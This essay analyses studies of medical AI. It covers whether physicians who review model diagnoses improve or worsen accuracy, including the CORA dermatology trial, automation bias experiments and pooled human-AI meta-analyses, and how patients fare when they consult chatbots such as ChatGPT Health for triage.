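*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists three studies with all the arms needed to test whether a physician who checks the model improves the result. In Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases, using either GPT-4 and conventional references or the references alone. Their 2025 trial gave 92 physicians five cases on patient management. McDuff and colleagues (2025) tested 20 internal medicine physicians on 302 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases.

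Those studies used GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, which are several generations old. In a newer study, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 42 orthopaedic physicians in China 40 written cases, first without help and then with suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last column of the table shows how much of the model's lead over unaided physicians disappeared when physicians had its help.

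| Study and measure | Physician alone | Physician with model | Model alone | Share of lead made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh 2024, diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh 2025, management score | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff 2025, top-10 accuracy | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Li 2026, intermediate physicians, top-1 accuracy | 42.2% | 68.8% | 90% | 56% |
| Li 2026, senior physicians, top-1 accuracy | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90% | 79% |

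Physicians with a model scored higher than physicians alone in every row, although the two-point gain in the 2024 trial was not statistically significant. Assisted physicians never scored higher than the model alone. In the management trial, the 0.7-point difference between assisted physicians and the model is too small to be meaningful with only five cases.

The 2024 trial shows that access to a good model can be nearly useless, but it provides little evidence of how well physicians review a model's answers. The physicians with GPT-4 had access to a chatbot, not a finished answer to check. One who asked it a single narrow question may never have seen anything like the answer that earned it 92 percent. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians had 60 minutes for all the cases, and those with GPT-4 averaged 519 seconds a case, compared with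 565 for the others.

The physicians in Li and colleagues' study saw a finished answer from Claude, with one main diagnosis and five alternatives. Across 1,680 pairs of first and second diagnoses, physicians went from wrong to right 435 times and never from right to wrong. But Claude's main diagnosis was right in 36 of the 40 cases, so physicians were shown the correct answer in 1,512 of the pairs. They gave only 1,243 correct final diagnoses in total, which means that in at least 269 of those 1,512 pairs, or 18 percent, they gave a wrong final diagnosis after being shown the right one. The researchers had warned them that the suggestions might be incorrect and asked them to appraise the output critically.

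The physicians also saw each case twice on the same day, so some of the improvement could come from the second look. The scoring was strict enough to count "dystonia" as wrong when the answer was primary hereditary dystonia, and this strictness may account for a few of the 269.

A much smaller comparison, *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, used five cases. Practitioners who used a model scored 33.6 points, about the same as the model alone (33.8), while unaided practitioners scored 29.0, but the three scores for diagnosis itself were almost identical.

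### What the model adds to a search engine

Two trials from 2026 did not report a model-alone arm, so they can't show whether physicians improved on the model. They do show how much the model's measured benefit depends on what the comparison group may use. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomly assigned 84 physicians to internet search alone or search plus RaDaR, a model the researchers had trained on rare diseases. Among the 76 who finished, unaided accuracy was about 12 percent in both groups. It rose to 28.0 percent with search alone and 49.4 percent with search plus RaDaR.

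The ALLIANCE trial found that an AI assistant improved physicians' diagnostic accuracy no more than ordinary search tools did. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a summary of the preprint by Kremer and colleagues, reports that 82 physicians diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases. Accuracy rose from 22.2 to 33.3 percent among those using Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic assistant, and from 23.3 to 35.0 percent among those using search tools. Physicians using the assistant took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for those using search tools.

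RaDaR may be the better tool for its cases, and a model trained on text about all rare diseases can help physicians more with those than with common ones. But in both trials, physicians with only a search engine improved by more than 11 points. If a study compares assisted physicians only with their own first guesses, the benefit it measures for the model will include some of that improvement.

### CORA and the convincing citation

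*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate c and s. The researchers built CORA, a retrieval system for dermatology that searches guidelines and a textbook, checks whether it has found enough, searches again if not, and then answers with citations. In their main experiment, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a hospital could run on its own computers.

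Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. They then saw CORA's answers with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Of the 736 answers, they changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

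Chanda and colleagues measure reliance with two rates, both ideally 100 percent:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that physicians adopted when their own first answer was wrong. It was 64.3 percent (110 of 171).
- Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that physicians resisted when their own first answer was right. It was 64.6 percent (31 of 48).

Both rates changed sharply with the citations.

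| | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

CORA's designers added citations partly so that physicians could check its answers. But when physicians who had the right answer thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one, they gave up their own answer about two-thirds of the time. They often failed to notice when a cited passage discussed the right disease and drug but didn't contain the fact needed to answer the question.

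The 34.8 percent comes from only 23 decisions, and its confidence interval runs from 17 to 53 percent. The researchers also did not vary the citations at random. Physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have been persuaded by the answer first and then judged the cited passage generously. A hospital that relies on citations as a safeguard would have a problem whether the citations or the answer persuaded physicians, but better citations could fix it only if the citations did.

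### Did CORA do better alone?

Chanda and colleagues report that the assisted physicians did not exceed CORA's own accuracy, and their counts show that the physicians fell short of it. CORA was right in 473 of the 521 decisions where the physicians' first answer was right and in 171 of the 215 where it was wrong, for an overall accuracy of 87.5 percent (644 of 736). Its accuracy was also 87.5 percent on the 192 questions that three physicians rated. Of these, 80.2 percent had a supportive citation. CORA was right on 92.9 percent of those with a supportive citation and 65.8 percent of the rest.

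CORA alone was therefore 4.9 percentage points more accurate than the physicians checking it. The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers, so c is 0.34, and changed 67 of its 644 right answers to wrong ones, so s is 0.10. The ratio of c to s is 3.2, but checking a model this accurate improves the result only if the ratio is above 7. The break-even accuracy for these physicians was 76 percent, so they would have improved the results of a model less accurate than that.

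The title of the paper warns of false reliance, but most of the loss came from too little reliance. Physicians abandoned a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times. They failed to adopt its right answer in place of their own wrong one 61 times. (In the other six spoiled cases, the physician and CORA had both been right and the physician switched to something else.)

The 92 percent resistance had a drawback. In 75 decisions, no citation seemed supportive and either CORA or the physician was right, but not both. CORA was right in 50 of them and the physician's initial answer in 25. The physicians' final answers were right in 40, whereas always following CORA would have given 50 right answers.

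The physicians knew some things that CORA didn't. Choosing the right answer whenever either they or CORA had it would have produced a score of 94.0 percent, 6.5 points above CORA's. But the physicians couldn't tell well enough when to use what they knew.

These were exam questions, with no patient to examine, and the researchers used only those for which CORA rated its sources sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. The result may not hold for harder questions, on which CORA would probably be less accurate and review more useful. With a stronger model, review would be less useful. CORA scored 93.0 percent with GPT-5 on the larger question set, and at that accuracy the ratio of c to s would have to exceed 13 for review to improve the result.

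### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. Those with automation bias accept a machine's wrong advice when their own judgement or other evidence should have prevailed, which lowers c. Those with algorithm aversion reject a machine's advice even when the machine is known to be more accurate, which raises s.

Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course in using and criticising AI output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers gave one group unaltered recommendations and planted errors in the other group's recommendations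 for three of the six cases.

Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group received wrong advice on only half the cases, so if their scores on the other half were unaffected, they scored about 28 points lower on the cases where the advice was wrong.

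The scores for the top diagnosis give rough estimates of c and s. With correct advice, physicians named the right diagnosis 90.5 percent of the time, so s is about 0.10. The group that received planted errors in three of the six cases averaged 76.1 percent overall. If they also scored 90.5 percent on the three cases without errors, they scored about 62 percent on the three with errors, so c is about 0.62.

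Radiologists rated mammograms much less accurately when given a wrong suggestion than when given a correct one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

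| Reviewers | c | s | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, dermatology questions | 0.34 | 0.10 | 76% |
| Physicians trained in AI literacy, planted errors | about 0.62 | about 0.10 | about 87% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 49% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 0.46 | 0.18 | 72% |

I would not apply these numbers directly to a clinic. The mammogram study did not use a language model, and errors that researchers plant may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. But every break-even accuracy in the table is below 90 percent, and the best models in several of the comparisons above score about 90 percent. A better model could also lower c, because its remaining mistakes will tend to be hard for anyone to spot.

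Automation bias can also appear as misplaced confidence. In the RaDaR trial, physicians using the model were confident or very confident in 65.9 percent of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1 percent for those using only search. A confident physician is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague, so her error may go uncorrected for longer.

According to Medical Economics' account of the *JAMA* article, algorithm aversion appeared in about three-quarters of the studies that looked for it and was strongest among highly trained experts. Radiology has a clear example of experts giving too little weight to a machine's output. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School on 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. An AI model ranked the scans by likelihood of disease better than 78 percent of the radiologists did, but seeing its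 output did not improve their accuracy on average.

The physicians who used CORA also relied too little on its advice, but calling this aversion would be unfair. Nobody had told them how accurate CORA was or whether any of its answers had been right. A careful physician who doesn't know an adviser's record will sometimes reject good advice.

Warning physicians not to accept the model's wrong answers can easily lead them to reject more of its right ones, and vice versa. A physician who has heard that the model hallucinates will question more of its wrong answers, which raises c, and more of its right ones, which raises s. If the model is right nine times in ten, the rise in s applies to nine times as many cases as the rise in c.

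### Does review drag down a superior model?

The main evidence for the *JAMA* claim is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

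The analysis expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A g of 0.5 means half a standard deviation. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but trailed whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Which side was better made a large difference:

- Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46.
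- Where the AI was better than people, the combination trailed the AI, by 0.54.

In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people working with an AI did better than the AI alone at one task and worse at another, although the interface and the AI's 73 percent accuracy were the same for both. People classifying birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would raise c and lower s in the formula.

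This evidence supports the claim fairly strongly, but only about 20 of the experiments concerned medicine, according to Medical Economics, and almost all the AI predates current language models. The comparison also makes the combination of human and AI look slightly worse than it is, because it uses the higher of their two separate scores, and which score is higher depends partly on luck. This bias is largest when the two scores are close, so it probably explains little of the half-standard-deviation loss in experiments where the AI was better.

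An update on generative AI reached a similar result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The 0.35 comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Without the outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to 0.20, which is still statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, and the tasks again come from many fields.

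The clinical evidence cited for the claim that physicians worsen the model's results is weaker than the general evidence. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that teams rarely do better than both the clinician and the AI working alone. The *JAMA* article cites this review for the finding that teams did not outperform the AI alone, which does not show that they did worse than it. CORA and the orthopaedic study are better evidence that physicians worsen the results, at least on written questions.

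Written questions also remove the best reason to have a physician check the model, which is that she may notice something at the bedside that the model wasn't given. In the three-arm studies, both had the same facts, so she could correct the model only by reasoning better. If the man with the blood clot had typed only "sharp chest pain" and the model had suggested a strained muscle, a physician who saw his swollen calf could have overruled it without any special skill at judging AI output. Such errors should raise c well above the 0.34 in CORA. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence still uses fixed written cases. Its own experiment also found signs of over-reliance, even though the model made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient.

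The *JAMA* article also compares medicine with chess, where teams of people and computers once beat computers alone but by 2017 no longer did. Unlike a chess program, which has the full position, a diagnostic model has only the information someone has typed or measured. When that information omits something important, a physician who can find it may improve the answer even if the model reasons better.

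For most physicians today, the choice is between working with a model and working without one, and the same pooled analyses favour working with one. The loss from physician review matters when a hospital could safely let the model decide alone. Even on a task where the model is more accurate than physicians, letting it decide alone may be unsafe because of the kind of errors it makes.

### When some errors are worse than others

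Accuracy counts a missed embolism and a misnamed rash as one error each. Suppose that the model errors a physician corrects would have caused an average harm of H, and the errors she introduces cause an average harm of h. Review then reduces total harm if

(1 − m)c × H > ms × h.

In the first example, with m at 0.90, c at 0.5 and s at 0.10, review lowered accuracy from 90 to 86 percent, adding 90 errors for every 50 it removed. It would still reduce harm if the errors it removed were more than 1.8 times as harmful as those it added. For CORA, with 67 errors added for every 31 removed, the ratio would have to exceed 2.2. Both ratios seem plausible.

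None of the three-arm studies reports harm in this way, so nobody knows whether the ratio is usually that high. A physician is probably better at noticing a tenfold overdose than a slightly wrong ranking of two similar diseases, which is a reason to have physicians review the model's output. But most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions, and a missing test is hard to notice when everything in the plan is sensible. Overruling the model can also be dangerous, for example when a physician changes its diagnosis from an embolism to a strained muscle because she has seen many strained muscles that month.

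A higher accuracy score also does not guarantee fewer dangerous errors. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that models' safety results on NOHARM correlated only moderately with their scores on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge. A hospital that uses only an accuracy score to decide whether to keep physician review could therefore end review for a model that is usually right but sometimes makes dangerous errors.

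### Can a better design change the result?

Physicians in most of these studies reviewed every case in the same way, with little indication of which answers were likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial to Qazi and colleagues' study, tested such a signal with 72 AI-trained physicians. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

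The traffic light improved the physicians' review, but the trial doesn't show that the physicians were necessary. Software could have used the same three ratings to reject bad recommendations without a physician. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes on its own, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

The form of the model's explanation also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments of image cases. Step-by-step reasoning from the model improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. This makes sense, because a radiologist can find the faulty step in a chain of reasoning but has little to check in a list of plausible diseases.

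Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, however, found no significant effect of explanations across all its experiments. One possible reason is that people need to learn what a good explanation from a particular system looks like. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 74 papers behind that analysis. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the papers had a condition in which participants saw the right answer after each case.

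With explanations but no such feedback, combinations did worse than the better of person and AI by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but this estimate rests on 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways. Adding feedback is promising, but the evidence is thin and it is hard to do in medicine, where an emergency physician, for example, often never learns what happened to a patient she sent home.

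Another option is for physicians to review only some cases. Rajpurkar proposed letting AI read the cases in which it is confident and giving the rest to clinicians, who would see the AI's output only when they are unsure themselves. The formula shows why dividing the work could help even if physicians don't get better at checking. Suppose a model is confident in 80 percent of cases and right in 97 percent of those, and is right in 62 percent of the rest, which gives 90 percent overall. A physician with c at 0.5 and s at 0.10 would lower overall accuracy to 86 percent if she reviewed every case. If she reviewed only the cases where the model is uncertain, she would raise accuracy there from 62 to about 75 percent, and overall accuracy to about 93 percent.

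*AutoAnalysis* found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although that comparison was exploratory. But under the scheme in the example, 24 of every 1,000 patients would get a confident wrong answer that no physician looked at.

Whether a physician's review improves the result depends on having a signal that separates the model's weak answers from its strong ones. Missing citation support seems too weak a signal in CORA's case. CORA's answers were right far less often when no citation seemed to support them, but even in those cases, when exactly one side was right, it was CORA twice as often as the physician.

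## What happens when patients consult a model themselves

A patient who consults a model alone has to supply the facts and then decide whether to believe the answer. A model's score on a written case measures neither of these skills. Let d be the probability that a correct diagnosis comes up somewhere in the conversation, and k the probability that the patient then adopts it. Let o be the probability that the patient thinks of a correct diagnosis when the model hasn't mentioned one. Then

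accuracy of the patient with the model = dk + (1 − d)o.

A model that is nearly perfect on written cases can still leave patients with the wrong idea if d or k is low.

### A trial with 1,298 people

The best measurement comes from the Oxford study that Wachter and Emanuel argued about. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of ten scenarios, such as being a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The conditions behind the scenarios ranged from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism. For each scenario, they chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

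Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain it. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on that list.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to chat with GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home. In a survey afterwards, most people in this last group said they had used a search engine or gone straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

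| Model | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one in conversation | Participants named one in their final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

People without a model were more likely to name a relevant condition. Their odds were 1.76 times those of people with a model, which puts their success rate at no more than about 48 percent. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, and people with a model chose correctly less than 44.2 percent of the time. The models alone averaged only 56.3 percent on that question, so even with perfect communication, many people would have chosen the wrong level of care.

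Emanuel and Baker-Butler's objection that the participants were describing somebody else's illness applies to the search group too, so it can't easily explain why people with a chatbot named fewer relevant conditions than people with a search engine. It might explain part of the difference if an imagined illness is harder to describe to a chatbot than to look up.

### What people left out and what they took away

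Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in 68.6 percent of conversations, so d was 0.69. Fewer than 34.5 percent of the final answers included one, so k was at most about 0.5, meaning that at least about half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition left it out of their answer.

The first loss came largely from missing facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later, sometimes in response to the model's questions. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

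Doctors take a history for this reason. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis for 66 of them. Doctors know which questions to ask, but these participants had to guess which details mattered.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two conversations, a model started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail.

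The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

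All three models are now old, and none was a reasoning model. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models. A model that takes a proper history, as AMIE did at the Boston clinic, should raise d. But if d rose to 0.95, the models' accuracy with the full scenario, and k stayed at 0.5, about 47 percent of people would reach a relevant condition through the model, roughly what the search group managed without one. To do much better than a search engine, a model also has to leave people with the right conclusion, perhaps by giving one recommendation instead of listing possibilities.

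Developers also cannot assume that a better test score means better results with patients. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on exam questions about a condition while the people using it scored below 20 percent. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, but their scores on the ten scenarios had no relationship to those of real people. This is a reason to be cautious about every result in this field that relies on simulated patients.

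### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. In each of these 60 vignettes, they varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a misleading remark about how serious the problem was. This made 16 variants of each vignette and 960 responses in total.

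For each vignette, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already set one correct level for half of the vignettes and two acceptable levels for the other half.

ChatGPT Health made headlines for under-triaging emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, or 52 percent. But these responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses to a separate set of textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta). Pooling the two sets gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17 percent. Neither percentage estimates how often ChatGPT Health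 would under-triage real emergencies, because real patients don't have these six conditions in these proportions.

ChatGPT Health did well when the emergency was already obvious and worse when the danger was that the patient would deteriorate. In one asthma response, it identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. All five errors on ketoacidosis came in the version with blood tests, where some normal values seemed to lead the model to underestimate the danger.

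Misleading remarks, such as a friend saying that it was nothing serious, made a difference in the vignettes with two acceptable levels but had no significant effect where only one level was correct. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, the recommendation shifted in 13.3 percent of responses with such a remark and 3.3 percent without. The paper's odds ratio of 11.7 makes this fourfold rise sound larger than it was. Some of the remarks were falsely alarming rather than reassuring, and 21 of all 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. Such remarks can therefore influence the advice, but this test does not show that they often make it unsafe.

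The responses about suicidal thoughts were more troubling. When a 27-year-old described thoughts of an overdose, all 16 responses included a banner with a crisis line. None did when the same message also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk. Only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts triggered the banner.

### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also said it had built the product for follow-up questions and had released it to only a limited group at the time, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The objection is reasonable because the test had told the model to choose a level without asking any questions.

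Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They couldn't use ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region, so they gave the 60 original vignettes, without the variations, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency vignettes, the under-triage rate depended heavily on how the model had to answer:

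- With the original prompt, it was 17 percent.
- With the case rewritten in a patient's words and a free answer, it was 50 percent.
- With the same rewritten case and a forced choice of one letter, it was 21 percent.

Free answers therefore raised the measured rate of under-triage, whereas OpenAI's reply would suggest that they lower it. But the graders had labeled every free answer that counted as under-triage as advising care within 24 to 48 hours, when these answers typically told the patient to get seen the same day. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if these were high or they couldn't check. The graders scored the main recommendation and ignored the instruction about when to go to the emergency department.

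A physician who reviewed some of the answers found the same-day advice safe and doubted that an asthma patient who can speak in full sentences must always go to an emergency department. But Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay. If we leave out asthma because physicians disagree about it, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate falls to 5 of 32 responses, or 16 percent, and all 5 were on a single scenario.

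OpenAI is right that a one-message test can't measure a conversation. Sixty percent of the free answers in the replication depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37 percent included a direct question. But a longer conversation gives the patient more to do. Advice to go to hospital "if your ketones are high" helps only a patient who has test strips, uses them and then rereads the advice. Bean and colleagues' participants could send as many messages as they wanted, and they still didn't benefit from most of the models' medical knowledge.

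Most later tests, including the two described here, again had no people using the chatbots. Xiao, Liao and colleagues put patients' questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026). ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8 percent of the high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 percent and Grok 4.1 22 percent. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 112 vignettes, each turned into a single message containing every fact needed for the right decision. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test competing products such as Microsoft's Copilot Health, and tests of the general models behind such products can't show how the products themselves behave.

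### Out of 1,000 users

Suppose that 1,000 people with new symptoms ask a chatbot what to do. Twenty have an emergency, 500 need an ordinary appointment and 480 could safely look after themselves. If people recognise a share e of the emergencies and a share s of the cases that need no care, then

missed emergencies = 20(1 − e) and needless visits = 480(1 − s).

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of written or real cases. Laypeople without a model recognised 67.9 percent of emergencies and 35.6 percent of cases that needed no care. The older language models in the review recognised 66.7 percent of emergencies and 10.8 percent of cases that needed no care.

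The other source, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is a randomised trial. In March 2024, 299 people in Germany judged how urgently a case needed care, read ChatGPT's answer to a full description of the case, and judged it again. They recognised 68.2 percent of emergencies before reading the answer and 90.9 percent after, but the share of cases they correctly judged to need no care fell from 16.3 to 8.1 percent.

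| What people rely on | Missed emergencies (of 20) | Needless visits (of 480) |
|---|---|---|
| Their own judgement, rates from the review | 6 | 309 |
| Their own judgement, rates from the trial | 6 | 402 |
| Their judgement after reading ChatGPT's answer, same trial | 2 | 441 |
| An older model's advice, followed exactly | 7 | 428 |
| ChatGPT Health's advice, followed exactly | 10 | 311 |
| The same, with the textbook emergencies included | 3 | 311 |

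The second and third rows make the fairest comparison because they describe the same people and cases. Reading ChatGPT's answer prevented between four and five missed emergencies but led to 39 needless visits, or about nine for each emergency caught. Most people would accept nine needless visits to catch a heart attack, although staff at a clinic with a three-week waiting list might not.

However, only 22 people had an emergency case. The percentages fit a rise from 15 to 20 people who recognised it, which was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 54.8 to 54.2 percent, because five more people recognised an emergency but seven fewer recognised that a case needed no care. The researchers also wrote the question for the participants, so nobody could leave out an important symptom.

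The ChatGPT Health rows show what would happen if everyone followed the model's advice exactly. Most of the needless visits it recommended were ordinary appointments, and it told nobody who could have stayed at home to go to an emergency department. The difference between 10 and 3 missed emergencies comes entirely from which emergencies the researchers included.

The table has no row for web search because there is no separate rate for emergencies. The Oxford trial found that people chose the right level of care about as often with search as with a chatbot, and participants in every group tended to underestimate the urgency of the problem. If all 1,000 people waited for an ordinary appointment, all 20 emergencies would go without urgent care at first. Depending on the length of the wait, some of those patients would get worse and go to hospital anyway, and some of the 480 would recover and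 cancel. A model that catches even half of the emergencies would be a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise wait.

### When the alternative is nobody

Access is the strongest argument for letting patients use these models now. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), though some of them want help with a medical bill or an insurance appeal. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that people in underserved rural areas of the United States send nearly 600,000 healthcare messages a week, and that seven in ten of its health conversations take place outside clinic hours. Clinics are closed for most of the day, so that share is less striking than it sounds, but patients with a worrying symptom at night can still ask a model when their physician is unavailable.

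Patients also use models to catch what physicians missed. OpenAI describes a case in which ChatGPT checked a man's medication list and flagged a risk to his kidneys and possible drug interactions. Bean and colleagues cite a newspaper report that ChatGPT explained a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to. Such cases show that models can catch missed problems, but not how often, because cases where a wrong suggestion leads a patient to demand a scan are rarely reported. The risk is lower for these patients than for someone deciding whether to seek care, because they already have a physician who can test the model's suggestion before anyone acts on it.

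The largest trial showing a benefit had physicians involved in the same way. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2,069 patients at two health centres either used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist or saw the specialist directly. PreA took the history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations after using PreA were 28.7 percent shorter (3.14 minutes against 4.41), and patients found it easier to communicate. Specialists rated the coordination of care at 3.69 with PreA and 1.73 without it. Patients who used PreA alone did as well as those helped by a staff member, which suggests that people can give a chatbot a useful history when it is designed to ask for one. The trial's main results concern time and communication, so they don't show whether patients got better diagnoses.

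Tools built for deciding where to seek care may also help patients more than a general chatbot does. In the German trial, another 301 people read advice from Ada Health, an app that assesses symptoms, and their accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent. Xi (2026), summarizing a study by Cotte and colleagues for the website 2 Minute Medicine, reports that a symptom-assessment platform made patients less uncertain and their use of care more appropriate. These results don't transfer directly to chatbots, but they are good evidence that patients can benefit from a machine's advice without a physician present.

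### What a patient can check

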